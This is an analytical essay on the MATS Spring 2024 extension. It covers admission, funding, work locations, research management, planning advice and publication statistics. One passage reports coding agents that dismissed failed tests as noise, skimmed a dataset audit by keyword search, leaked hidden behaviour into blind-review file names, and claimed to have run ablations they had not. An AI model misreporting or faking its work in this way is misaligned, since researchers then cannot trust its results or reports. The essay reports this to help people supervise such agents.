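# The MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective and Its Lessons for Research After a Fellowship

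## What the extension was, who took part and what the report measured

MATS is a research fellowship in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It pairs newcomers with mentors, experienced researchers who supervise their projects. MATS stood for ML Alignment and Theory Scholars in 2024 and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. Its participants, then called "scholars", are now called "fellows".

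Each MATS cohort starts with a main program of about ten weeks. Participants can then apply to stay on for an extension phase, in which they continue their research with less supervision. MATS calls the Winter 2023-24 main program 5.0 and the extension that followed it 5.1. The 5.1 extension officially ran from April 1 to July 25, 2024, and MATS published a retrospective on it in February 2025.

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (2024), by utilistrutil, Rocket and colleagues (the first two names are forum usernames of MATS staff), gives a longer account of the main program. MATS accepted 63 of 429 applicants, almost half of them students. They worked from January 8 to March 15, most of them in Berkeley, California. Mentors met their scholars at least once a week, and the median scholar got two hours a week with a mentor. MATS also organized twelve guest seminars, a seven-week series of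 discussion groups and a good deal of networking. Scholars had to write a Research Plan halfway through the program and give a ten-minute talk at a closing symposium.

Fifty of the 63 applied to extend. MATS accepted 36, which is 72% of the applicants and 57% of the original cohort.

### Why scholars stayed on

Almost all the scholars who extended told MATS they did so because, after ten weeks, they had just begun to build momentum and were still far from publishable results. Many said that the extension is often the only part of the fellowship that produces work outsiders can inspect and credit, such as a paper or a codebase. When utilistrutil and colleagues asked scholars at the end of the main program what stood between them and a career in AI safety, over 60% named their publication record, the most common answer.

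The extension's timing helped scholars submit papers. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, closed on May 22, and an ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability (the study of how neural networks work internally) had a May 29 deadline. A scholar who started on April 1 therefore had seven or eight weeks to turn a half-finished project into a submission.

The extension gave scholars more time, but MATS aimed for "little to no formal structure" and let them start later than April 1. Mentors stayed involved but usually met scholars less often. Research managers, staff who meet scholars regularly about progress and obstacles, therefore had a larger role. Scholars near an office could still attend events. In London these were a weekly session of lightning talks, Thursday talks by outside organizations such as Apollo Research, and one visit to Google DeepMind. All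 36 scholars worked full-time and nobody left early.

One of them, Sara Price, called the extension "the most valuable part of MATS" because it left more room to explore independently and collaborate with people who had other mentors. Scholars who had wanted more structure might have disagreed, and some reported feeling more isolated than in Berkeley.

### Admission

MATS looked at three things: the mentor's endorsement, the Research Plan, and whether the scholar had secured money from somewhere else.

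Requiring an endorsement probably kept few people out. Halfway through the main program, mentors rated 56 scholars on how strongly they believed each should receive further support to continue in AI safety. utilistrutil and colleagues report a mean of 8.1 on a scale where 5 meant a moderate preference and 10 a very strong belief. If the endorsements followed these ratings, most scholars received an endorsement.

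The Research Plan had three parts, which ten MATS alumni graded out of 100 points:

- a threat model, setting out the danger from AI that motivates the research (20 points);
- a theory of change, explaining how the research would reduce that danger (40 points);
- the planned activities and outputs (40 points).

The median plan scored 76. It is less clear how much the grade counted, because one passage in the 2024 account lists it among the criteria for admission, while another describes the grades as only "occasionally" informing the decisions. According to MATS, some scholars in the previous cohort neglected the plan because they already had funding and did not expect it to affect their chances much.

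Scholars in 5.1 had to find their own funding, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made many small grants to individuals working on AI risk, or from Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder. During the main program, a partner organization, AI Safety Support, had offered them stipends of $4,800 a month.

The funding requirement also informed MATS's own evaluation. MATS called outside funding "an important input" because a grant meant that someone external had assessed the research. This is reasonable, since a mentor who has spent ten weeks on a scholar may want the project finished, and MATS has an interest in its own cohort doing well. A grantmaker can compare the proposal with applications from elsewhere and fund one of those instead.

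The check was not fully independent of MATS, though. MATS had designed the Research Plan around the LTFF's application form, and many scholars reused parts of the plan in their applications. Thomas Larsen, an LTFF grantmaker, ran a workshop for scholars on how the fund makes decisions. MATS had also noted that mentors may evaluate their scholars for both MATS and outside grantmakers. The same document and the same mentor's opinion could therefore influence both MATS's evaluation and a grantmaker's.

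Still, only 30 of the 42 scholars who applied to the fund for the extension got a grant. Another five had arrived at MATS with grants they could use, so 35 people had funding, and 36 were admitted. The two groups may not have been identical (Open Philanthropy may have paid for some, and some LTFF grantees may have gone elsewhere), but the closeness of the numbers suggests that funding decided more cases than the other two criteria did.

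### Where they worked

Scholars could work from the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) shared office, from FAR Labs in Berkeley, or remotely. The table shows the split for extension 5.1 as MATS reported it in May 2024 and again in the retrospective. It also includes the preceding extension, 4.1, for comparison.

| | 4.1 (25 scholars) | 5.1, reported May 2024 | 5.1, final figures |
|---|---|---|---|
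| LISA, London | 16 (64%) | 56% | 45% |
| FAR Labs, Berkeley | 2 (8%) | 11% | 11% |
| Remote | 7 (28%) | the remainder (33%) | 45% |

The final column adds up to 101%. The nearest whole numbers are 16, 4 and 16 scholars out of 36, which round to 44%, 11% and 44%. By either set of percentages, most scholars were not in London. The retrospective's statement that "most scholars come to London", the traditional hub of the extension, was true of 4.1 but not of 5.1. The number at LISA seems to have stayed at 16 while the cohort grew.

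Those who worked remotely mainly cited visas and personal reasons. In London, scholars could get a visa for up to six months of independent research, while the United States typically limits visits to three, and the UK time zone made some mentors easier to reach. Although the London scholars had signed up for the LISA office, MATS reports that 58% worked there regularly, 25% less often, and 17% hardly or not at all. LISA use also required a separate invoice for each scholar, which made extra administrative work for everyone involved.

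### What the retrospective rests on

Henning Bartsch was the primary author of the retrospective, with Matthew Wearden, Cameron Holmes and Ryan Kidd as co-authors. All of them belonged to the MATS team, so this is a program's account of itself. They drew on three kinds of evidence:

- an offboarding survey near the end of the extension, with 16 responses, mostly from scholars based at LISA;
- a second survey, with interviews, about five months after the extension, with 18 responses;
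- interviews and discussions with MATS staff.

Sixteen responses are 44% of the cohort, and eighteen are half. By comparison, 56 of the 63 scholars completed the main program's final survey. MATS itself warns that the samples are small and that those who chose to respond may not represent the rest. It adds that careers often take longer to settle than the follow-up allowed, since the data end in early December 2024.

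Only 18 scholars answered the follow-up survey, so each one counts for 5.6 percentage points, and a career outcome reported for 6% of scholars represents a single respondent. Even if the 18 had been a random half of the cohort, a figure near 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way. They were not a random half. People with a new job or a paper to report may have been more likely to respond, although those still looking for work may have been keener to stay in touch. The offboarding survey is more clearly skewed, because remote scholars made up close to half of the cohort but few of the respondents. Its findings on career plans therefore mostly describe people who had the London office and its events.

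To support its findings, MATS notes that they agreed strongly with staff impressions and informal conversations with alumni. A skeptical reader would have good reason not to rely on this, because the staff ran the program they were judging and the informal conversations presumably over-represent the same alumni who answer surveys. Fourteen scholars applied to extend but were not among the 36, and another thirteen never applied. These 27 could have served as a comparison group, but the retrospective has no data on what they did between April and December. Such data would have helped to separate the effect of the extension from the effect of already being a promising researcher with a grant.

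### The terms in 2026

The terms of the extension have changed a lot since the retrospective. MATS was still advertising a four-month extension for its Winter 2024-25 cohort. For Winter 2026, an older version of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* listed four to six months. The current version lists six or twelve months, and MATS now arranges the funding itself, covering a stipend, housing and compute. MATS's call for the Winter 2027 cohort lists an extension stipend of $7,680 a month, a fifth more than the $6,400 MATS pays during the main program.

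Unlike in 2024, fellows do not have to write a grant application in the middle of a ten-week project and wait for the answer, or fit the remaining research and a job search into four months. The extension has also grown. MATS's *Extension Program Manager* (2026), a job advertisement, mentions recent cohorts of 70 to 80 fellows.

The acceptance rate for extension applicants has risen only slightly, from 72% in 2024 to roughly 80%, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page. The share of all fellows who continue has risen more, from 57% to about 75%, according to MATS's call for Summer 2026. If both newer figures hold for the same cohorts, over 90% of fellows now apply to extend, up from 79% in 2024. That would fit the idea that having to raise their own money used to deter fellows from applying, though longer extensions and better pay could also explain the increase.

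Under the new terms, applicants no longer need an individual grantmaker's approval to enter the extension. This removed the one part of admission that MATS valued because it came from outside. MATS now both selects the fellows and arranges their funding, though reviewers still assess applicants and assess fellows again when they want a further extension.

The old arrangement could not have continued unchanged in any case, because the LTFF has closed. *Closing the LTFF*, written by one of its managers, explains that they decided to step back from the work and judged that a new team should build a record under a new name. The successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, also makes grants to individuals, typically between $10,000 and $150,000. The change hardly affects fellows in the MATS extension, but it matters to people whom MATS turns down, or who finish a fellowship without a funded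 extension and need to pay for the same months independently.

Applicants still need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement, and working remotely now also depends on that endorsement. MATS encourages fellows to work from Berkeley, London or Washington, D.C., but offers no visa support for the London office. The six-month research visa that suited a four-month extension in 2024 would cover only half of a twelve-month one.

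## Planning and running the research months

A scholar who started the 5.1 extension on April 1 had 115 days and almost no fixed obligations. When MATS asked scholars to compare their output with their initial goals, about a third said they had fallen short, about a third had met their goals and about a third had exceeded them. MATS also asked alumni for advice to future extension scholars, and much of it concerns choices to make before the first day or soon after.

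### The plan before the first day

Alumni recommended having a clear work schedule and a plan before starting, and being ready for much more independence than in Berkeley. Every scholar already had a Research Plan, but it was about seven weeks old by April 1. A scholar who started the extension with the February plan might spend April on experiments that the March results had already made pointless.

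The opposite mistake is to reopen the choice of topic. Boyd Kane, a MATS fellow from January to March 2026, writes in *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (2026) that their team spent about five of its twelve weeks exploring before choosing a project. As far as Kane could tell, most teams took two weeks at most. A scholar who started exploring on April 1, 2024 and took five weeks would have had about 16 days left before the NeurIPS deadline. It seems sensible to plan the first month in detail and keep the rest flexible, since many scholars valued the freedom to change direction.

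The daily schedule also needs some thought, because some scholars had trouble with motivation and productivity during the extension, which alumni of 5.1 called "a marathon rather than a sprint". In the main program, MATS takes care of many everyday needs, such as meals and housing. Kane found working from about 9 a.m. until almost midnight surprisingly sustainable under those conditions, though other fellows later told Kane that these hours were longer than average.

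### Where to work, and with whom

The main argument for an office in London or Berkeley is that the people there know things nobody has published yet. While in Berkeley, Kane avoided two dead ends because other fellows mentioned over dinner that someone was already pursuing the same ideas. A remote scholar can ask about such work on MATS's Slack, but has to know what to ask.

Working from home can still be the better choice for part of the time. Kane spent the first months of the 2026 extension at home in Cape Town for stability, while preparing a NeurIPS submission with a coauthor, then moved to London. Alumni of 5.1 advised anyone working remotely to choose their location and working conditions carefully and consider at least visiting one of the offices.

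Remote scholars risk losing touch. In the feedback on 5.1, scholars asked staff to be more proactive so that people would not "fall through the cracks", and to create more ways for remote scholars to meet others. Few remote scholars answered the offboarding survey, so the feedback may understate the problem.

Alumni also advised finding collaborators early and warned against isolating oneself "in pursuit of productivity". utilistrutil and colleagues found that the median scholar could name five more potential collaborators at the end of the main program than at the start, so most already had people to ask. Even in a shared office, getting to know people might mean "awkwardly walking up to them", according to one piece of advice. Working with others also takes extra effort, since everyone has to agree on the question and keep the code working on several machines.

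In one case from the retrospective, some new scholars were extending the work of an earlier MATS scholar, but they didn't know about this person at first and nobody introduced them. MATS estimates that an early conversation could have saved them several weeks. If "several" means three, that is about 40% of the time between April 1 and the NeurIPS deadline.

MATS thought its staff could make such introductions when the same research manager had looked after both projects, but that this would be difficult across whole cohorts. It also expected mentors to point scholars to relevant work. Neither is guaranteed, so before they start, scholars should probably spend an afternoon asking their mentor, their research manager and the alumni Slack who has already tried something similar. According to Kane, nearly every AI safety paper now has at least one author on that Slack.

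### What to expect from the mentor

Because mentors were less available in the extension, alumni advised planning for a mentor who is largely absent. It helps to agree before April 1 on how often to meet, how quickly the mentor will read drafts, and who else can answer technical questions.

A scholar who sees the mentor every two weeks gets three or four meetings in the 51 days before the NeurIPS deadline. One of those should cover whether to submit at all, and another should cover the draft. Kane recommends answering a mentor's Slack messages quickly, because busy mentors are often free to reply only for short periods, and a midweek answer can save days.

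For the regular meetings, Kane's team kept a single slide deck with each week's new slides at the front. They added an appendix of example prompts and training data, which let the mentors see what the experiment had actually done. Kane sometimes learned at these meetings that a full day's work could never have worked, which was unpleasant, but meeting less often could have wasted much more time. Alumni of 5.1 also advised asking for feedback early and regularly.

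### A calendar for the 2024 dates

The example schedule below, which MATS did not issue, is for a scholar who started on April 1 with a half-finished project. It works backward from the NeurIPS deadline.

| Date (2024) | Days since April 1 | What the scholar should have finished |
|---|---|---|
| April 1 | 0 | A settled research question, working code from the main program, and a check that nobody else is about to publish the same result |
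| April 12 | 11 | A small version of the main experiment that runs from start to finish; a decision with the mentor on whether to aim for NeurIPS |
| May 3 | 32 | The main results |
| May 10 | 39 | Control experiments, and a full draft for the mentor and research manager to read |
| May 15 | 44 | Revisions after their comments, and a final title and abstract |
| May 22 | 51 | The NeurIPS submission |

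This leaves three weeks for the main experiments, with very little slack. A scholar who started on April 15 would have had 37 days in total and would have needed the small experiment to be working already.

The most important date is probably April 12. If the small version doesn't work by then, the ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability is not much of a fallback, because its May 29 deadline allows only one extra week. The scholar would do better aiming for a later conference or a blog post than rushing to write up weak results.

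After May 22, nine weeks remained. A scholar working on interpretability could spend the first week shortening the paper for the workshop, if the workshop accepted papers under review elsewhere. The scholar could then take a week off, spend two weeks releasing the code and explaining the results in a post, spend four weeks on a follow-up experiment, and use the last week to document everything for whoever continues the work. Job applications would also take perhaps a day a week, so the follow-up has to be small, and there would not be time for a second full paper.

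MATS concluded that many scholars would benefit from matching their projects to conference deadlines and setting milestones, because they tended to focus on hands-on tasks and neglect planning. Fellows with six or twelve months have more deadlines to choose from, but they can also put off the first one for longer.

### Research management

MATS used to offer "Scholar Support", optional one-on-one sessions on planning, productivity and communication. The staff who ran them usually did not meet the mentors, and two scholars with the same mentor might see different staff members, so it was hard for anyone to notice problems that a whole team shared.

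During the Autumn 2023 extension, MATS's program coordinator in London and one mentor, Ethan Perez, tried something else. As utilistrutil and colleagues describe it, a staff member held a mandatory weekly check-in with each of Perez's scholars and asked four questions:

- How is the project going?
- What are the main bottlenecks?
- Has anything changed in how much computing power you use or need?
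- Do you have any feedback for Ethan?

The staff member condensed the answers into a weekly report for Perez, who said the notes added "almost all of the value" of his own one-on-one check-ins. MATS then made research management its main form of support. For 5.1, it offered research management to all scholars by default and expanded the London team to two full-time positions. The research managers also became more involved in the projects, especially by helping with conference papers.

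Cameron Holmes, who co-wrote the retrospective and managed research in London in 2025, describes the work in more detail in *About my Job: Research Manager*. Holmes met each scholar for about 30 minutes a week and spent roughly another hour per scholar on follow-up, such as commenting on drafts, helping with applications and refining the notes for mentors. At that rate, two managers would each have needed 12 hours a week for the 16 or so scholars at LISA in 2024, or 27 hours a week for all 36. The larger load is possible but leaves less time for events and operations, which Holmes also worked on.

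Holmes tried both to support scholars' plans and to challenge them, and found challenging them harder. If a manager is encouraging but not critical enough early in a project, the scholar can run uninformative experiments. Holmes didn't think a manager always needs deep technical understanding to prevent this, since questions about priorities, collaboration and uncertainty help with many projects. Mentors might not entirely agree, since 40% of those who had a research manager suggested more research experience when utilistrutil and colleagues asked what skills research managers could develop.

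#### How much it helped

The best figures on research management come from the main program that preceded 5.1. In that program, utilistrutil and colleagues asked scholars and mentors how much more they had accomplished because of research management, how many productive hours they had gained from it over ten weeks, and how large a grant they would have accepted instead.

| | Scholars, median | Scholars, mean | Mentors, median | Mentors, mean |
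|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accomplished | 10% | 14% | 10% | 12% |
| Productive hours gained | 10 | 21 | 4 | 8.9 |
| Value as a grant | $1,000 | $1,711 | $3,000 | $5,900 |

The means are well above the medians for hours and money, so a minority of scholars seem to have benefited a great deal. The answers are also hard to reconcile, because ten hours is only 2.5% of a 400-hour program, yet the median scholar reported accomplishing 10% more. Both could be true if the managers mainly helped scholars choose better work rather than work more hours. It is equally possible that the scholars' estimates were poor, since they couldn't observe the same ten weeks without a manager.

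utilistrutil and colleagues also asked whether mentors could and would have given the same help. Only 7% of scholars thought that their mentor would probably or certainly have stepped in and done it better. Among the mentors who answered, 57% said they would probably not have spent the time. This seems more informative than the percentages, because mentors know their own schedules.

Scholars' average estimate of how much more work they got done with a research manager later rose to 18%, according to a post by MATS research managers about their job. One of them, Daniel Filan, points out that at that rate a manager with six scholars would add about as much work as one more scholar, but he calls it "plausible but not obvious" that the numbers can be taken at face value.

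MATS concluded in the retrospective that research management had helped more in the extension than in the main program, largely because mentors were less involved. That explanation is reasonable, but the retrospective gives no figures on hours, output or value to compare with those above.

#### Scholars who did not know how to use it

Some scholars, especially junior ones who had rarely had a manager before, were unsure how to use one. The managers were available and approachable, but that doesn't help someone who doesn't know what to ask for. MATS considered writing an overview of the managers' services with example cases, and thought managers should be more direct in offering guidance.

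Holmes's list of services gives a fair idea of what a scholar can ask for. It includes weekly goals, daily written updates, criticism of a research proposal, comments on a draft, introductions to collaborators and preparation for a meeting with the mentor. The last is especially useful when the meetings are short. *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months at MATS*, by another MATS research manager, describes a default of 30 minutes a week with the mentor, spent entirely on research, while the manager helps with "literally everything else". (MATS's own FAQ promises at least an hour a week during the main program.)

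#### Who should write the reports?

A commenter on the Winter report by utilistrutil and colleagues suggested that research managers gradually stop writing the updates to mentors and help scholars write their own. The commenter considered communicating well with a mentor one of the most important "soft skills" for research, and thought scholars would learn it by writing the updates.

A respondent from the MATS side agreed that the skill mattered but said scholars have very little time in the ten-week program, and every hour spent on reports takes time from research or other support. The respondent suggested teaching it in a workshop late in the main program, or during the extension, instead. Another research manager had previously used a compromise in which scholars edited the reports before they went to Perez.

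Scholars have more reason to write their own updates during the extension, since they have more time and will soon work in places without a research manager. But they may hide problems from a mentor who will later evaluate them, and a manager's report can include what they leave out. One mentor valued the reports as a check on what the scholar did not say directly. Another switched from group meetings to individual ones after scholars passed on feedback through the research manager. So it would make sense for scholars to write up their progress and next steps, and for the manager to report difficulties and complaints separately, with the scholar's consent.

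### How much structure

The scholars who gave feedback all valued the extension's autonomy and uninterrupted time. Most liked having fewer events and commitments than in Berkeley. Some of them also felt isolated, or missed the energy of working alongside the whole cohort. Their suggestions to MATS included soft deadlines, regular exchanges of research progress across the cohort and optional group discussions, particularly for remote scholars.

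These wishes conflict less than they seem to. Nobody in the feedback seems to have asked for the full Berkeley schedule back, and a scholar can ignore a soft milestone or skip an optional discussion. In the main program, MATS had just enrolled scholars in weekly strategy discussions by default, letting them opt out. The median scholar attended four of the seven, and utilistrutil and colleagues report that over half would have preferred fewer. MATS decided to make the discussions opt-in.

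Scholars who have lost motivation or contact are probably the least likely to sign up for optional events. A half-hour weekly check-in with a research manager, which goes ahead unless the scholar declines it, should reach more of them. Cohort exchanges can then stay optional, and a written milestone every month or so would give the manager something concrete to ask about.

MATS has moved toward more structure. Holmes lists milestones for extension scholars among the events the London team organized in 2025, and in 2026 MATS advertised for someone to run the extension day to day and connect fellows, research managers and operations staff. Structure is easier to justify for an extension of up to a year, where a fellow could make little progress for two months without missing a deadline.

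### Technical gaps

Scholars in 5.1 mostly learned technical skills by doing their projects. Some fields had good tools and tutorials, including TransformerLens for interpretability and Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models. Workshops from the main program, including one on engineering practices by the researcher John Hughes, were useful later. Few scholars had serious trouble because of missing documentation. Scholars struggled more with research methods and the details of machine learning code than with basic programming.

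Most participants accepted trial and error as a normal part of research, but some wanted structured resources, technical mentoring or pair programming. They named three gaps in particular: managing and storing experimental results, keeping software environments consistent within a team, and using reinforcement learning (training by reward) on language models.

Shared tools can cover much of the first two. In *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, Hughes and Perez published two code repositories for experiments with language models, so that fewer researchers would have to build everything themselves. In 2026, Kane recorded every experiment with Weights & Biases, an online service that tracks runs and their results. Kane also kept data and trained models on one storage volume that all rented machines could reach. A Docker container, a packaged copy of the software setup, gave every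 machine the same environment but added two to six minutes to the startup time of each new machine.

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own, make such setups much quicker to build. Kane had Claude Code write small tools for reading training data and making interactive plots. Agents help less with reinforcement learning. They can write the training code, but somebody still has to pay for the runs and work out why one failed. In early 2026, MATS budgeted $1,000 per fellow per week for computing, or $12,000 over the program. A few fellows who used reinforcement learning spent more than $40,000. MATS planned to double the budget for the next cohort.

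#### Checking the agents' work

Supervising the agents is also a problem that scholars in 2024 hardly had to think about. Kane, whose advice is personal and not MATS's, found that Claude wrote working code very fast but was careless about science. It dismissed failed test cases as noise. When asked to audit a dataset, it sometimes searched for likely keywords instead of reading the responses. It frequently spoiled "blind" reviews by including the hidden behavior in the file name. When Kane ran four substantial experiments at once, all four had critical logical flaws, because Kane could not keep track of enough detail to supervise them. Running two at a time worked, with perhaps one or two agents on smaller tasks such as graphs.

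Kane used models from early 2026 and warned that the details would soon be out of date. Tan (2025) described a similar difficulty in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that the bottleneck had moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work. Tan found agents claiming to have run ablations (experiments that remove part of a system to see what changes) when the code showed they had not. Tan's system checks whether the agent followed its plan, whether repeating the experiment gives the same result, and whether the finding extends to new cases. A scholar can make the same checks by hand for the few results a paper depends on.

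How much of the coding to hand over to agents depends on the time available. BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* recommends handing over all of it in a 30-hour sprint, because there isn't time to learn both engineering and research, and choosing good experiments is the more important skill. A scholar with four months or a year has time to learn enough engineering to catch an agent's mistakes, and doing so is probably worthwhile. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more expertise people had, the more work Claude did per instruction. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the study covers coding in general, not research by fellows, but the result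 fits Kane's experience.

In the 2024 calendar, agents would mainly shorten the three weeks of main experiments. The week for controls and the first draft should stay, and some of the saved days should go to reading the data and rerunning the main result from a clean start, rather than all of them going to more experiments.

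## Judging the research output

MATS reports that about 75% of the extension scholars published their results, counting conference papers, preprints, codebases, and posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where AI safety researchers discuss their work. About a third of scholars fell short of their own goals, so some of those who published were probably still disappointed.

The outputs MATS counts take very different amounts of work. A scholar can write a forum post in a day or two without anyone's approval, while a NeurIPS paper takes months and must pass peer review. A codebase can be a tool that other researchers rely on or a set of scripts that only its author uses. The 75% figure therefore shows that most scholars finished something and made it public, but it is weak evidence of the work's quality.

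It is also close to what earlier cohorts achieved. For its *Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), MATS surveyed 72 alumni of its first four programs and found that 68% had published alignment research during or since MATS, most commonly as a LessWrong post. The comparison is loose because some of these alumni had had two years to publish and the survey was not limited to people who had done an extension.

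### The two meanings of 57%

MATS also gives a figure of 57% for more formal publications, but defines it in two ways. In the retrospective's summary, it is the share of *published* scholars whose work was accepted at a conference, which would be about 43% of all scholars (0.75 × 0.57), or about 15 of the 36. In the body, it is the share of the "total cohort" who published a peer-reviewed paper, which would be 20 or 21 scholars.

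MATS doesn't state the denominator, and the percentages aren't enough to work it out. The two surveys and the full cohort give possible denominators of 16, 18 and 36, but no whole number of people out of any of these rounds to 57%. Eight out of 14 does, and 14 of the 18 follow-up respondents would be 78%, which MATS might have called "around 75%". That would favor the lower figure. But if staff knew the outcomes for 28 scholars, 21 of them would be exactly 75% and 16 would be 57%, which fits the higher figure. Anyone quoting the result should probably give the range, 43% to 57%.

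Both figures are lower than mentors might have hoped. Halfway through the main program, MATS asked mentors what their scholars could achieve within a year if they wanted to. The mentors thought 43 of 56 scholars (77%) could get a first-author paper into a top conference. The 57% may include coauthors and workshop papers, which are usually easier to get accepted, and it covers only scholars who had extra months to work. But mentors were judging what was possible, and MATS stopped collecting data about two months before the year was up.

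### One paper from a sprint to NeurIPS

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), by Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda (the mentor), began in the main program and later appeared at NeurIPS. The paper was unusually successful, but it shows what a scholar can add during the extension.

The project was about MLPs, blocks of artificial neurons that make up a large part of a language model. In 2024, researchers often used sparse autoencoders to study models. These break a model's internal activity into "features" that ideally each have one meaning. An autoencoder can show which features are present in an MLP's output, but not how the MLP computed them.

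During a two-week sprint for MATS 5.0, the team tried to trace features back through the MLPs using approximations, and published the results as a forum post. Their later paper cites the post as an example of a method with a serious limitation: it can describe a connection between two features only for a particular input, not for the model as a whole.

Their solution was the transcoder, an idea that others had proposed but not explored in detail. A transcoder is a wider replacement for an MLP, trained to minimize

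‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

where x is the input, TC(x) is the transcoder's output and z(x) lists how active each of its features is. The first term penalizes output that differs from the original MLP's. The second penalizes activity, so that only a few features are active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two.

The contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is then a simple product:

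(activity of the earlier feature on this input) × (its output direction · the later feature's input direction)

The second factor is the same for every input, so researchers can calculate it once to learn how the two features are connected in general. In one test, the team worked out what a feature responded to without reading the text that activated it. They traced it back to features for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening parenthesis, and guessed correctly that it detected semicolons in academic citations.

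Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) announced the method in a forum post, *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, on April 30, four weeks into the extension. They credited the work to both MATS 5.0 and 5.1. By then, they had trained transcoders only for GPT-2 small, an old model with about 120 million parameters. They had judged how interpretable the features were by looking at 30 from one layer, knowing that all 30 came from a transcoder.

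The paper has much stronger tests. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on two more models, the larger with 1.4 billion parameters. They also mixed 50 transcoder features with 50 autoencoder features and looked for patterns without knowing which was which. They found clear patterns in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, so the transcoders were about as interpretable as the autoencoders. They acknowledge that they tuned the learning rate only for the transcoders and that they studied only a few circuits.

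The two scholars had about three weeks between the forum post and the NeurIPS deadline, although they could revise the paper afterwards. The preprint of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* appeared on June 17 and was revised on November 6. Both scholars had grants from AI Safety Support, which paid the main program's stipends, and Dunefsky also had one from the LTFF. They thank Matthew Wearden, a co-author of the retrospective, for detailed feedback on the manuscript. MATS says its staff increasingly gave this kind of help during the extension.

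The project could enter MATS's figures at several points:

| Output | Published in some form? | Accepted at a conference? |
|---|---|---|
| Post from the sprint | Yes, if MATS counts work from the main program | No |
| Post and code, April 30 | Yes | No |
| Preprint, June 17 | Yes | No |
| ICML 2024 workshop paper | Yes | Depends on whether workshops count |
| NeurIPS 2024 paper | Yes | Yes |

ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine learning research, lists the workshop and NeurIPS versions separately, so a simple count of papers would include the project twice. A count of published scholars doesn't show how many papers they wrote, because two scholars who write one paper both count, so 20 published scholars could mean 20 papers or ten. When MATS advertised its ninth program, it counted papers instead, reporting more than 115 preprints from over 450 researchers.

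None of these counts measures whether people used the work, but in this case they did. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies transcoders to AI models of individual biological cells.

### Did scholars who extended publish more?

MATS has since tracked alumni publications over a longer period. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of an unsigned analysis of MATS data dated May 10, 2026, gives the results by cohort. The analyst assigned each person to the last phase they took part in, so someone who did both 5.0 and 5.1 counts under 5.1. The table shows how many people had at least one publication.

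| Cohort | Last phase was the main program | Last phase was the extension | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 / 5.1 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 22 points |
| 6.0 / 6.1 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 32 points |
| 7.0 / 7.1 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 10 points |
| 8.0 / 8.1 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 15 points |

For 5.0 and 5.1 alone, the gap could be due to chance. Its standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 26 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 25), or about 13 points, which gives a rough 95% interval from −3 to +48. But the gap goes the same way in all four cohorts. Averaging the four, with more weight on the larger ones, gives about 20 points and an interval of roughly 9 to 31. So people who extend probably publish more often, though the gap alone doesn't show why.

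MATS may have selected people who were already more likely to publish, which could explain their output without any effect from the extension. A scholar whose project had failed by March was less likely to get the mentor's endorsement and an outside grant, or to want to continue for four more months. Others may have skipped the extension because they had a job or a degree to return to, and not every job leads to publications.

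Some evidence suggests that people differ in this way before they arrive. The same analyst built a model to predict who would publish, using application information such as education and coding test scores. In four cohorts, the model scored a publisher higher than a non-publisher 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The samples were small and the analyst tested the model on the same people used to build it, so its real accuracy is probably lower. The analysis doesn't include a prediction for 5.0 or 5.1.

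The table also omits 11 of the 36 scholars who extended, but only one of the 27 who did not. Some of the 11 may have returned for a later cohort and been counted there. If none of the 11 published anything, the publication rate for scholars who extended would be 19 of 36, or 53%, and the gap between the two groups would disappear. If all of them did, the rate would be 83%.

Comparing the two groups within a row of the table is more useful than comparing rows, because both groups in a row started at the same time, while later cohorts have had less time to publish. The low rates for 8.0 and 8.1 therefore don't mean that the program got worse.

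The extension's advantage is also smaller by other measures. The median number of publications per person was one in both 5.0 and 5.1, and the average number of citations was 41.7 and 45.9, respectively. A few highly cited papers can change these averages a lot, but there is no sign here that scholars who extended produced far more influential work.

#### Checking the survey figures

The later analysis's 76% for 5.1 doesn't necessarily confirm the retrospective's 75%, because the two figures probably measure different things. The later analysis describes its data as counts of papers and citations and covers about 17 more months, while the retrospective includes posts and code. The 76% is more comparable to the 43% to 57% who had a conference or peer-reviewed paper by December 2024, and a rise from there to 76% is plausible as slower papers came out.

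The data also suggest that alumni who answer surveys publish more than the rest. Six people whose last phase was 5.0 and four whose last phase was 5.1 answered a MATS survey in the third quarter of 2025. All ten reported a publication, compared with 33 of the 51 people in the table. If ten people were picked at random from those 51, the chance that all of them had published would be only about 1%. MATS (2026) advises treating the survey as an upper bound for this reason.

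Still, the survey and the publication data agree fairly well for cohorts 6.0 to 7.1. Their rates differ by at most 11 percentage points, and the survey's rates aren't consistently higher. It's therefore hard to say how much lower the retrospective's figures would be if all 36 scholars had answered.

### Would the papers have appeared anyway?

For its 2024 alumni analysis, MATS asked alumni whether their publications would have happened without the program. Of the respondents, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have. Only 68% of alumni had published anything, so the 78% is presumably a share of those who answered this question, not of all 72 alumni.

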